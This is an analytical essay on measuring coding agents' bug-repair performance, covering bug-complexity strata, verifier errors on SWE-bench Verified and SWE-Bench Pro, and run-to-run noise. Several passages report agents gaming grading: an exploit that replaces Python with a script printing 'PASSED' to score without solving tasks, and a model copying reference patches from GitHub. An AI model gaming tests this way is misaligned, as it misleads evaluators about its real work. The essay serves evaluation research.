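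The repair rates are also higher than any one tool's because a bug counts as repaired if any of six combinations succeeds. Together the combinations repaired 397 of the 640 bugs (62%), while the best single combination repaired 295 (46%).

The repair rate for a category of bugs also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues assembled 211 bugs of middling complexity, excluding those that at least five of the six combinations had fixed. GPT-5 in ChatRepair repaired 175 of them (83%) with its ordinary settings, compared with 75 for DeepSeek-V3.2. An expensive model can nearly solve a category that cheaper models only half solve.

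### Do complex bugs depend less on knowing where the fault is?

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3.2 in both tools with the faulty lines marked, with only the wider block around them marked, and with no marks. Without marks, CodeCorrector's repairs fell from 295 to 112 and ChatRepair's from 292 to 205.

They measured the effect within each group of bugs by an odds ratio, which is the odds of repair (successes divided by failures) without marked lines divided by the odds with them. A ratio of 1 would mean that removing the marks made no difference, and ratios further below 1 mean that removing them did more harm. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the marks made no difference.

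| Kinds of edit in the fix | Bugs | Odds ratio without marks | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 278 | 0.336 | < 0.001 |
| Two | 158 | 0.409 | < 0.001 |
| Three | 121 | 0.379 | < 0.001 |
| Four | 83 | 0.561 | 0.092 |

The effect is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold in every group but the last. Liu and colleagues infer that repair depends less on precise fault location as bugs become more complex.

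This does not follow, because a non-significant result is compatible with no effect but may be just as compatible with a large one. The odds ratio and *p*-value for the 83 bugs imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.29 to 1.10, which includes both 1 (no effect) and 0.336, the estimate for the simplest bugs.

The *p*-value also depends on the size of the group. If the group had contained 278 bugs instead of 83, with the same odds ratio of 0.561 and otherwise similar data, the *p*-value would have been about 0.002. A reader who compared only the significance labels would then have concluded that location matters for every group.

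The claim is about a difference between two effects, so the analysis has to test that difference directly. This is an interaction test. Let *L* be 1 when the tool gets no marks and 0 when the lines are marked, and let *C* be 1 for bugs with four kinds of edit and 0 for bugs with one. A single regression then covers both groups:

log(odds of repair) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*L* + *b*₂*C* + *b*₃*LC*.

The odds ratio for removing the marks is e^*b*₁ for simple bugs and e^(*b*₁ + *b*₃) for complex ones. If location matters equally for both groups, *b*₃ is zero. Liu and colleagues' claim holds only if *b*₃ is positive.

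They do not report such a test, but their figures are enough for a rough one. The estimate of e^*b*₃ is 0.561 / 0.336 = 1.67, which is in the direction they claim. If the uncertainty for the simple bugs is smaller by as much as the group's larger size implies, the 95% interval for this ratio runs from about 0.8 to 3.6 and the *p*-value is about 0.19. The data therefore do not establish a difference. An analysis of the original results could be more precise, because the same bugs appear under every condition and each can be compared with itself.

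The other way of sorting the bugs gives little support either. When the tools got the wider block instead of the exact lines, the odds ratio was nearly the same for single-line bugs (0.502) and for bugs with several hunks and several lines (0.497). With no marks, the most complex group lost less than the simplest (0.451 against 0.315), but bugs with several one-line hunks lost about as much as the simplest (0.311).

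An interaction can also depend on whether the effect is measured in odds ratios or percentage points. Suppose that removing the marks has an odds ratio of 0.336 in two groups of bugs. If the tool repairs 60% of the first group with marks, it repairs 34% without them, a loss of 26 percentage points. In the second group, a tool that repairs 20% with marks falls to 8%, a loss of 12 points. Complex bugs can therefore seem less sensitive to location just because the tool was already failing on most of them. An evaluator should choose the scale before looking at the results.

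### Objections to the measures

Fix size is known only after somebody has fixed the bug, so it can't help decide which incoming bugs to give to an agent. It can still sort bugs in a benchmark, where every bug already has a reference patch.

Bug reports alone are of limited use for sorting incoming bugs by complexity. In Al-Haque and Johnson's data, features of a report's wording, such as its length and the number of ambiguous pronouns, predicted agents' success only slightly better than chance. Ge and colleagues did somewhat better by using a language model to rate each task from its report. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their predictions on SWE-bench Verified scored 0.79, compared with 0.72 for using only each agent's average success rate. Adding the reference patch, the tests and the repository raised the score to 0.85.

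A more serious problem is that the size of the fix reflects one developer's choices. In the requests bug, the developers replaced one function name at the faulty call, while SWE-agent inserted three lines above it. If the project had merged the agent's version, that part of the fix would count as a multi-line insertion instead of a one-line relabelling, even though the bug is the same. Such differences are common. Gru, the best agent in Chen and Jiang's study, changed exactly the same files as the developers in 87% of the tasks it resolved, but exactly the same functions in only 24%. Fix size is therefore a noisy measure of any single bug's complexity, though it can still separate large groups of bugs.

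Sorting bugs by agents' results avoids this dependence on the reference patch but can be circular. If "hard" bugs are defined as those that agent A failed to fix, A will have fixed none of them. The same bias arises in milder form whenever the agents being compared help define the difficulty groups, as with SWE-Bench Pro V2's Hard split.

The remedy is to estimate difficulty from other agents' failure rates. Lee and colleagues' results suggest this can work. They split 125 agents into two groups by provider, scaffold, date or overall performance, and ranked the 500 Verified tasks by difficulty separately in each group. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. But failure rates fall as agents improve, so a stratum defined as "the hardest third of the tasks" is more durable than one defined as "tasks that at least 80% of agents fail".

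All four measures can also produce groups with too few bugs for a precise success rate. For a success rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1/√*n* on either side, where *n* is the number of bugs. That is 5 percentage points for 400 bugs, 10 for 100 and 15 for 42. The best agent solved 8 of the 42 tasks (19%) in the one-to-four-hour tier, with an interval from about 10% to 33%. The 58.2% repair rate for Liu and colleagues' 67 bugs with several one-line hunks has an interval from about 46% to 69%, so it is weak evidence that these bugs are easier than the groups at 50.0%.

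### Fixing the strata before any run

An evaluator should choose the complexity measure and cut-offs, and assign every bug to a stratum, before running any of the agents being compared. With four measures and several cut-offs for each, there is probably a way to divide the bugs that makes any given agent look better on "complex" ones by chance. An evaluator who has seen the results can choose that division without intending to mislead anyone.

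For bugs from repositories, the number of hunks and files in the reference patch is a sensible default measure, because it is easy to compute, repeatable and related to success in several studies. Human time estimates are a useful second measure where they exist. If the two measures rank agents differently on complex bugs, the evaluator should report both results. Difficulty from item response theory is worth using when enough outside agents have already tried the same bugs. Producing those results from scratch is expensive. Ge and colleagues put the cost of an average run on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500.

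Predicted difficulty is a rough substitute that takes less work to obtain. Lee and colleagues' predictions were right about which of two tasks was harder in 68% to 74% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Two or three strata are usually enough. When Lee and colleagues divided predicted failure rates into five equal ranges, one range contained only one task from one benchmark and eight from another. An evaluator can avoid such small strata by counting the bugs in each stratum and merging the small ones before the runs begin. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the three tasks rated as taking more than four hours should be merged with the 42 in the tier below. The combined stratum still has only 45 tasks, so an evaluator who mainly wants to compare agents on long repairs needs to collect more long tasks.

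## When does passing the tests mean that the bug is fixed?

Passing the tests means that the bug is fixed only if the tests check everything the bug report asks for. If they also check things the report doesn't ask for, a correct fix can fail. Many tasks have tests that check too little or too much, because the developers wrote them to confirm their own fix and had no reason to consider other fixes.

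A verifier can therefore pass a wrong patch (a false acceptance) or fail a correct one (a false rejection).

### One task for each error

SymPy, a Python library for algebra, provides an example of false acceptance. A user reported that creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". This happened only with SymPy's automatic evaluation switched off, because the check for imaginary coordinates then gave a positive result for every input. The developers corrected the check, whereas a patch by an agent called CodeStory skips it whenever evaluation is off. This stops the crash but also lets SymPy create points that do have imaginary coordinates. The patch passed because the hidden tests never try to create such a point. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, exposed the fault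 with a one-line test that tries to create one.

The task pylint-4551 shows the opposite error. A user complained that Pylint's tool for drawing diagrams of a program's classes ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers say what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name, but the bug report doesn't mention that name. As OpenAI points out, an agent can fix the diagrams without creating a function with that name, and its patch will then fail with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

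### How often do wrong patches pass?

Wang and colleagues examined 877 patches by three agents that had passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's test files, not just those that the original pull request had changed. In this run, 68 patches (7.8%) failed tests that the reference patch passes. Counting these as failures lowers the agents' resolved rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

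They then built PatchDiff, a program that gives a language model the agent's patch and the reference patch and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Only 45 of these were among the 68 that had failed the wider developer tests, so most of the patches caught by either check were caught by only one of them.

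Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. From this they estimate that 11% of all accepted patches are wrong, and that these patches inflate the agents' resolved rates by about 6.4 percentage points (their abstract has 6.2). The 11% estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. Counting them all as wrong would give about 31%. Either figure could be too low, because PatchDiff used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, and nobody inspected the 594 patches that neither check had flagged.

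Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on many more agents in *UTBoost*. GPT-4o wrote extra tests, and two of the researchers reviewed cases where an agent's patch and the reference patch got different results. They found 26 Verified tasks with inadequate tests. Agents had passed those tasks with 584 patches, and 92 (15.7%) of them were wrong. In one task, the plotting library Seaborn had to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test removes values from both variables at once, so a patch passed even though it raises an error when only one variable has gaps.

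The verifier's program for reading test output was also faulty. When Django printed a test's result over two lines, the program could record a description such as "Tests altering of the primary key." as the test's name. Correcting this changed the lists of graded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches. Together, the new tests and the corrected program overturned 169 passes and changed 11 of 45 places on the leaderboard. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, followed by the startup devlo's with 54.2%. Amazon's lost seven tasks and devlo's lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

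The highest of these estimates comes from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Their program looks for code that is connected to the fix but that no test runs, and a model writes tests for it. A model then writes subtly faulty versions of the reference patch. If one passes all the tests so far, the model writes a test to reject it. The strengthened tests reject 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests. The score of the leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, falls from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moves it from first place to fifth.

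### Different from the reference patch, but wrong?

Yu, Cao and colleagues call all 2,184 of these patches incorrect. I think that goes further than their evidence, because a test written with the reference patch in view can enforce incidental details of that patch. Their program uses a model to find and loosen such tests. Even so, *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 had new tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch. The team revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation, but it may have missed others.

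The leading example in *SWE-ABS* is debatable. A Django task asks for the database password to be passed to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches don't, and they fail a new test with a non-text password. Whether they are wrong depends on whether Django should accept a number as a password, which is unclear from the request as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it.

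Many of the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues could not judge raise the same difficulty. In one task, Matplotlib could not save a figure to a file because the figure was attached to a canvas (the object it is drawn on), and a canvas cannot be stored. CodeStory's patch uses a common solution, which is to drop the canvas when saving and leave it empty after loading. The developers' patch keeps the canvas accessible after loading. The bug report doesn't say which behavior the user wanted.

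Older research on Java bugs gives some idea of how often such alarms are false. Wu and colleagues describe a study in which generated tests rejected 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. Inspection showed that ten of those labels were wrong and the other six alarms were false.

Wu and colleagues also point out that adding tests to a fixed set of patches can never raise the number that pass. So a lower score after strengthening the tests is not evidence that the new tests are better. Someone has to check that correct patches with a different design still pass.

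### How often do correct patches fail?

Studies of accepted patches cannot detect false rejections. The best-known evidence on these comes from OpenAI's review of February 2026. OpenAI took the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. A further team rechecked every problem that they raised. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the tasks, or 82, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

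- In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow, meaning that they enforced details of one implementation, as in pylint-4551.
- In 26 the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the bug report doesn't request. One SymPy pull request fixed three separate problems in a single function. The task describes one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

If the reviewers were right, at least about 82 of the 500 Verified tasks (16.4%) are flawed. The sample's 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set, because the sample was chosen for tasks that a strong model failed, and tasks with unfair tests are overrepresented among those. Some of the other 362 tasks may also be flawed, since a task with lenient tests is easy to pass and would seldom have entered the sample.

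If no agent could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The record at the time was 80.9%. An agent could exceed 83.6% by guessing a required name or remembering it from training, but the small gap suggests that there was little room left to improve by other means.

OpenAI's 2024 screening flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, according to *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026). It missed other tasks with such tests, probably because it is hard to see that a test is too narrow until somebody writes a good patch that fails it.

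### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro had similar problems, and in July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* put the share of broken tasks at about 30%. Dan and colleagues changed or removed 480 of its 731 tasks to make SWE-Bench Pro V2. They sorted the 480 by the main defect that they addressed:

| Defect | Repaired | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tests require something that the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
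| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The instructions give away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading program or its environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

For 223 of the 480 tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, often so that the verifier would run fewer unrelated tests, so 480 is not necessarily the number of tasks that had been producing wrong verdicts. The top two rows, which are closest to what OpenAI looked for in Verified, total 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark.

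Dan and colleagues searched for defects in two main ways. In the first, a model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch. In the second, four agent configurations attempted every task, and another model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure. The second method found 39 defective tasks that the first had missed. In one of them, a security scanner had to list the applications on a Mac. The instructions were to use the application's folder name if no other name was available, so agents reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. No agent had ever passed. After the instructions were changed to require dropping `.app`, all five systems that tried the task solved it.

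Twenty-three engineers decided what to do with the flagged tasks. They corrected instructions but did not change tests to match them, and they generally removed tasks whose tests were at fault. They checked each correction by blind re-implementation, in which a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the corrected instructions alone. They kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

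This is a good check for unstated requirements, because a person who has never heard of `get_annotation` is unlikely to invent it. But one success doesn't prove that every reasonable solution would pass, and the method can't detect lenient tests, since a solution passes those easily.

Lenient tests probably remain in V2. The engineers removed 33 tasks for inadequate tests, including one in which a cache that stores nothing would have passed. But Yu, Cao and colleagues were able to strengthen the tests for about half of a sample of 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, roughly the same share as on Verified. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that lenient tests were the most common fault in an audit of 100 random tasks. One of those tasks is to let forum users register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. Claude Opus 5's score of 99.4% on V2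 therefore shows that the verifier wrongly rejected at most four of its patches, but some of the 638 patches it accepted may still be incorrect.

Dan and colleagues also rebuilt the grading program. The old one could not grade a patch if the agent had edited a data file that the hidden tests also changed, and two models lost 44 runs this way. It also ran the tests in the environment where the agent had worked, so an agent could get full credit without touching the source code by replacing Python with a script that prints "PASSED". Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit of this kind that scored 100% on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro without solving a task. V2's grading program instead applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project.

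V2 also cuts the agent off from the internet. One model had copied the reference patch from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of those tasks once Dan and colleagues blocked the site. The verifier is correct to pass a copied patch, since the patch fixes the bug, but the score credits the agent with a repair that it didn't work out.

### Datacurve's audit

Datacurve states on its own page that, in its audit, SWE-Bench Pro's verifiers "produced 8% false positives and 25% false negatives". VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* gives 8.5% and 24%. According to the article, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and asked a language model whether each patch really solved the problem.

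Datacurve's page doesn't define its percentages for wrong patches that the verifiers accepted (8.5%) and correct patches that they rejected (24%). If VentureBeat is right that about a third of the attempts got wrong verdicts, both percentages must be shares of all verdicts, which gives an overall error rate of 32.5%. VentureBeat's wording suggests instead that the verifiers accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones, but then the overall error rate would lie between 8.5% and 24%, whatever the mix of patches.

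Suppose the verifiers pass 50 of every 100 patches, but 8.5 of those are wrong and 24 of the 50 they reject are correct. Then 50 − 8.5 + 24 = 65.5 patches are correct and 34.5 are wrong. The verifiers reject 24 of the 65.5 correct patches (37%) and accept 8.5 of the 34.5 wrong ones (25%), so they are much less reliable than the headline figures of 8.5% and 24% suggest.

Datacurve's exact percentages deserve little weight, although the audits by OpenAI and by Dan and colleagues make it credible that false rejection was common in the original SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, is a rival of SWE-Bench Pro, and Datacurve's audit reports error rates of only 0.3% and 1.1% for it. Datacurve also counted every disagreement between the verifier and the judging model as the verifier's mistake. The roughly 900 verdicts come from only 30 tasks, so a few tasks like pylint-4551 could account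 for much of the 24%.

### From the observed rate to the true one

Let *T* be the share of tasks for which an agent's patch is really correct. Let *α* be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong patch, and *β* the probability that it rejects a correct one. The observed resolved rate is then

*R* = *T*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *T*)*α*,

and solving for the true rate gives

*T* = (*R* − *α*) / (1 − *α* − *β*).

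Suppose an agent passes 300 of 500 tasks, so *R* = 60%, and that *α* = 20% and *β* = 5%. Then *T* = (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 53.3%, or about 267 correct patches. The verifier accepts 95% of those (about 253) and 20% of the 233 wrong patches (about 47), which adds up to the 300 passes.

If *α* and *β* are the same for two agents, and add up to less than 1, the better agent still gets the higher expected score. The errors only shrink its lead, in this example to three quarters of the true difference. The order can reverse when the error rates differ between agents:

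| Agent | True rate *T* | *α* | *β* | Observed rate *R* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 10% | 15% | 55.0% |
| B | 55% | 25% | 5% | 63.5% |

The verifier's errors change an agent's score by (1 − *T*)*α* − *Tβ*. Here they lower A's score by 5 points and raise B's by 8.5, which shifts the gap between them by 13.5 points in B's favor. The ranking reverses whenever the shift toward the weaker agent is larger than the better agent's true lead.

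Agents can easily differ in how often tests wrongly reject or accept their patches. An agent whose model has seen Pylint's later code may name its function `get_annotation` and avoid a false rejection. An agent that tends to suppress a symptom, as CodeStory did in SymPy, will have more false acceptances. Under the tests from *SWE-ABS*, Live-SWE-agent goes from 1.4 points behind TRAE to 3.2 points ahead, although some of that change could come from unfair new tests.

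Published audits seldom report *α* or *β*. The 11% that Wang and colleagues estimate is a share of the accepted patches, whereas *α* is a share of the wrong ones. For audits of that kind, a different formula is more convenient. If a share *f* of the accepted patches is wrong and a share *m* of the rejected ones is correct, then

*T* = *R*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *R*)*m*.

The three agents that Wang and colleagues studied had an average resolved rate of 58.5%. With *f* = 11%, the first term is 52%. The second term is unknown because the study excluded failed attempts. If about 15% of those were correct, the two kinds of error would cancel and 58.5% would be right. An audit that checks only accepted patches can only lower the score, because it misses correct patches that were rejected.

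### Judging the evidence behind a verdict

Wu and colleagues propose recording five things about any claim that a patch is correct. PatchDiff shows how this works:

| Part of the profile | What it covers | PatchDiff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote the tests, and what the agent saw of them | A model wrote them after the agents had finished |
| Behavioural scope | Which behaviour the tests exercise | At most ten functions per patch, all connected to the changed code |
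| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected results come from | The reference patch |
| Execution integrity | What ran, and how the researchers treated unstable results | 20 runs per version; one version must pass every time and the other fail at least once |
| Label adjudication | Who decides whether a discrepancy is a fault | One author, who discussed unclear cases with a second |

The profile describes the evidence without giving an overall grade, and Wu and colleagues have not measured whether two people would fill it in alike. It is mainly useful for keeping readers from treating different kinds of evidence as equivalent. Tests that the agent used while working, for example, are weaker evidence than tests it never saw. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 229 patches that passed model-written tests, but 50 of them (22%) failed the withheld tests.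 After the model revised its patches in response to the tests it could see, 251 passed those tests, but 64 of them (25%) failed the withheld ones. Revision therefore increased the number of patches that passed both sets of tests by eight, and the number that passed only the visible tests by fourteen.

An evaluator can also test the verifier itself. Zhang and colleagues give it patches of known quality: the reference patch, an empty patch, and the reference patch with one of its added lines removed. They drop a task if the verifier rejects the reference patch, and people decide any case where the verdict contradicts the researchers' expectation. Dan and colleagues ran a simpler check on V2 and confirmed that the reference patch passes and the empty patch fails on all 642 tasks. But pylint-4551 would also pass this check. To find false rejections, an evaluator needs correct patches that someone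 wrote without seeing the reference patch.

The most useful check when comparing two agents is to have people judge random samples of each agent's accepted and rejected patches, without knowing which agent wrote a patch or whether it was accepted. Reviewers will disagree about some patches, but the samples give separate estimates of *f* and *m* for each agent. The samples need to be fairly large. If 10 of 100 accepted patches are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for *f* runs from about 6% to 17%.

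## How much of a score is noise?

An agent that fixes 250 of 500 bugs today might fix 243 or 260 tomorrow, and its score would differ on another 500 bugs. These differences are noise, because the agent has not changed.

The standard error measures the typical size of the noise. For an agent that attempts each of *n* tasks once and has a resolved rate *R*, it is

SE = √(*R*(1 − *R*) / *n*).

A score of 50% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.25 / 500) = 0.022, or about 2.2 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 45.6% to 54.4%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

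### Two sources of noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the noise that comes from the choice of tasks from the noise that comes from the agent's behaviour on a particular run. Miller treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from an unlimited population of similar tasks. Let *x*ᵢ be the probability that the agent fixes bug *i* on any one attempt. The verdict is then *r*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ, where *ε*ᵢ is the luck of that attempt. It averages zero and has variance *σ*ᵢ² = *x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ). The variance of the score, which is the square of its standard error, is

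Var(*R*) = (Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²]) / *n*,

where E[*σ*²] is the average of *σ*ᵢ² over the population.

The first term is task noise. Some bugs are easier for the agent than others, so another sample of bugs could be easier or harder overall. The second term is run noise, which arises because the agent can fix a bug on one run and fail to fix it on the next. An agent that has a 50% chance of fixing each bug has only run noise. If an agent always fixes half of the bugs and never fixes the rest, it gets the same score on every run and has only task noise. Both agents have a standard error of 2.2 points on 500 tasks, and an evaluator who runs each of them once cannot tell them apart.

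### The same agent, ten times

An evaluator can measure run noise by running an unchanged agent repeatedly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports such an experiment with three models, each in two scaffolds and at two randomness settings. Each of the twelve configurations ran ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

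The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. For example, the model Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold scored 21.4% on one run and 26.4% on another. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, single runs of two equally good agents will differ by two points or more about a third of the time. A reported improvement of two points, based on one run of each agent, is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better.

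The three models resolved between 16% and 64% of the tasks. Scores can vary less from run to run when an agent rarely fails. For an agent that averages 95% on 500 tasks, the standard deviation between runs is at most about one percentage point.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the noise. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature controls how randomly it picks each one. At zero it always picks the most likely one. But computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, so when two tokens are nearly tied, either can be picked. In all six combinations of model and scaffold, the standard deviation was at least as large at temperature zero as at the usual setting.

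Setting the temperature to zero also changes the agent. In the simple scaffold nano-agent, it lowered the score of DeepSWE-Preview, a coding model unrelated to Datacurve's benchmark of that name, from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller adds that a lower temperature can turn run noise into task noise. An agent that would fix one bug 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may instead always fix the first and never fix the second. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the part of the variance that repeated runs cannot reduce.

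Tiny differences can have large effects because an agent works in a loop. The model produces each token from the text so far, which includes its own earlier tokens and the output of every command. Bjarnason and colleagues found that pairs of runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the transcript, so almost all of the work came after that point. For DeepSWE-Preview in nano-agent, the median first difference came at the fifth token at the usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero.

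One task was to let programmers loop directly over Django's `Paginator`, a class that splits long lists into pages. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. The first run searched only one file, at a guessed location for the class, while the second searched the whole directory. The first run put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the second solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the early difference in wording, but the runs also differed in many later choices, any of which might have been decisive.

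### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs also show how reliable an agent is. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent has solved a task in *c* of *m* attempts, the estimates are

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*) and pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A benchmark's pass@*k* or pass^*k* is the average over its tasks.

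Suppose an agent solves a task in 4 of 10 attempts. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 15 contain two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 15/45 = 67%. Six pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 6/45 = 13%. With *k* = 1, both measures equal the success rate of 40%.

DeepSWE-Preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Which figure matters depends on how people will use the agent. Pass@5 is relevant only if somebody can tell which of the five patches is correct, and users do not have the hidden tests. Pass^5 is more relevant to a team that wants the same kind of bug fixed every time without supervision.

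### How many runs are enough?

A power analysis gives the number of runs an evaluator needs in order to detect a difference of a chosen size. Suppose that two agents' true average scores differ by *Δ*, that each agent's score has a standard deviation of *σ* between runs, and that the evaluator runs each agent *K* times. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*K*). To be significant at the usual 0.05 level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

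*Δ* ≥ (1.96 + 0.84) × *σ*√(2/*K*), so *K* ≥ 2 × (2.80 × *σ*/*Δ*)².

With *σ* = 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 2 × (2.80 × 0.75)² = 8.8, or 9 runs of each agent. Detecting 1 point takes 36. Bjarnason and colleagues also give the numbers for their smallest and largest standard deviations:

| Difference to detect | *σ* = 0.7 points | *σ* = 1.5 points | *σ* = 1.8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
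| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Ge and colleagues estimate that one run of SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500. At that price, comparing two agents costs about $6,300 to $9,000 with 9 runs per agent, and $25,200 to $36,000 with 36.

The smallest entries in the table are too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the evaluator already knows *σ*. One run gives no information about *σ*. Two runs give a useful estimate if the evaluator compares them task by task. If they get different verdicts on a share *d* of the *n* tasks, then *σ* is about √(*d* / 2*n*). Disagreement on 20% of 500 tasks implies a *σ* of about 1.4 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends using task-level results this way. Calculating the standard deviation of a few overall scores is much less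 precise. In Wang's simulation of 100 tasks and five runs, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times as large.

The evaluator also has to choose *Δ*. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends using the smallest difference that would change the decision, and choosing it before anyone sees the results. Jarmak also describes a comparison on five tasks in which one configuration led another by 0.054. Its advantage of 0.300 on a single task was more than enough to explain the whole lead. After three repeats of each configuration, that task's advantage was zero and the overall lead was 0.0035.

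Teams that test agents on a single task of their own face much more noise. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. The six average scores differed by at most 0.0095 on their accuracy scale, less than the standard deviation of a typical pairing's runs, 0.0107. When they compared two agents using the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling two agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

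Those counts do not apply to a benchmark of 500 bugs, where much of the luck averages out, but they do matter to a company that tries two agents on one or two of its own bugs. A few attempts can still be worth making. Three could not rank the agents, but Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka reliably got a better program by keeping the best of three attempts that followed the task's rules.

### What more runs cannot fix

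If the agent attempts every task *K* times, Miller's formula becomes

Var(*R*) = (Var(*x*) + E[*σ*²] / *K*) / *n*.

Only the run noise shrinks. The model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The standard error for a single run at that score is 2.15 points, which leaves about 1.85 points of task noise (2.15² ≈ 1.1² + 1.85²). These are the approximate errors, in points, for different numbers of runs:

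| Runs | Run noise | Task noise | Total standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.85 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.85 | 2.01 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.85 | 1.88 |

Ten runs cost ten times as much as one but reduce the total error by only an eighth. Treating the 5,000 verdicts as 5,000 separate tasks would give an error of 0.7 points, far below the real one. Miller warns against this because ten attempts at one bug provide little information about other bugs.

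Task noise matters less when two agents attempt the same bugs, because much of it cancels out. When Wang compared two versions of one model on SWE-bench Verified, the remaining task noise was about a sixth of the run noise. Extra runs are much more useful in such comparisons.

Results from single runs can make it hard to separate run noise from other variation. Dan and colleagues found that the task, the model and the scaffold left 65% of the variation in verdicts on SWE-Bench Pro V2 unexplained. They counted only one attempt per task for each combination of model and scaffold, so the 65% includes both run noise and lasting differences in which tasks suit which model. More runs would reduce only the run noise.

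### Bugs from the same repository

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent, but bugs from the same repository are not. The usual standard error is therefore generally too small.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of tasks in the same group. With *r*ᵢ꜀ as the verdict on task *i* in repository *c*, it is

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ꜀ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*r*ᵢ꜀ − *R*)(*r*ⱼ꜀ − *R*)).

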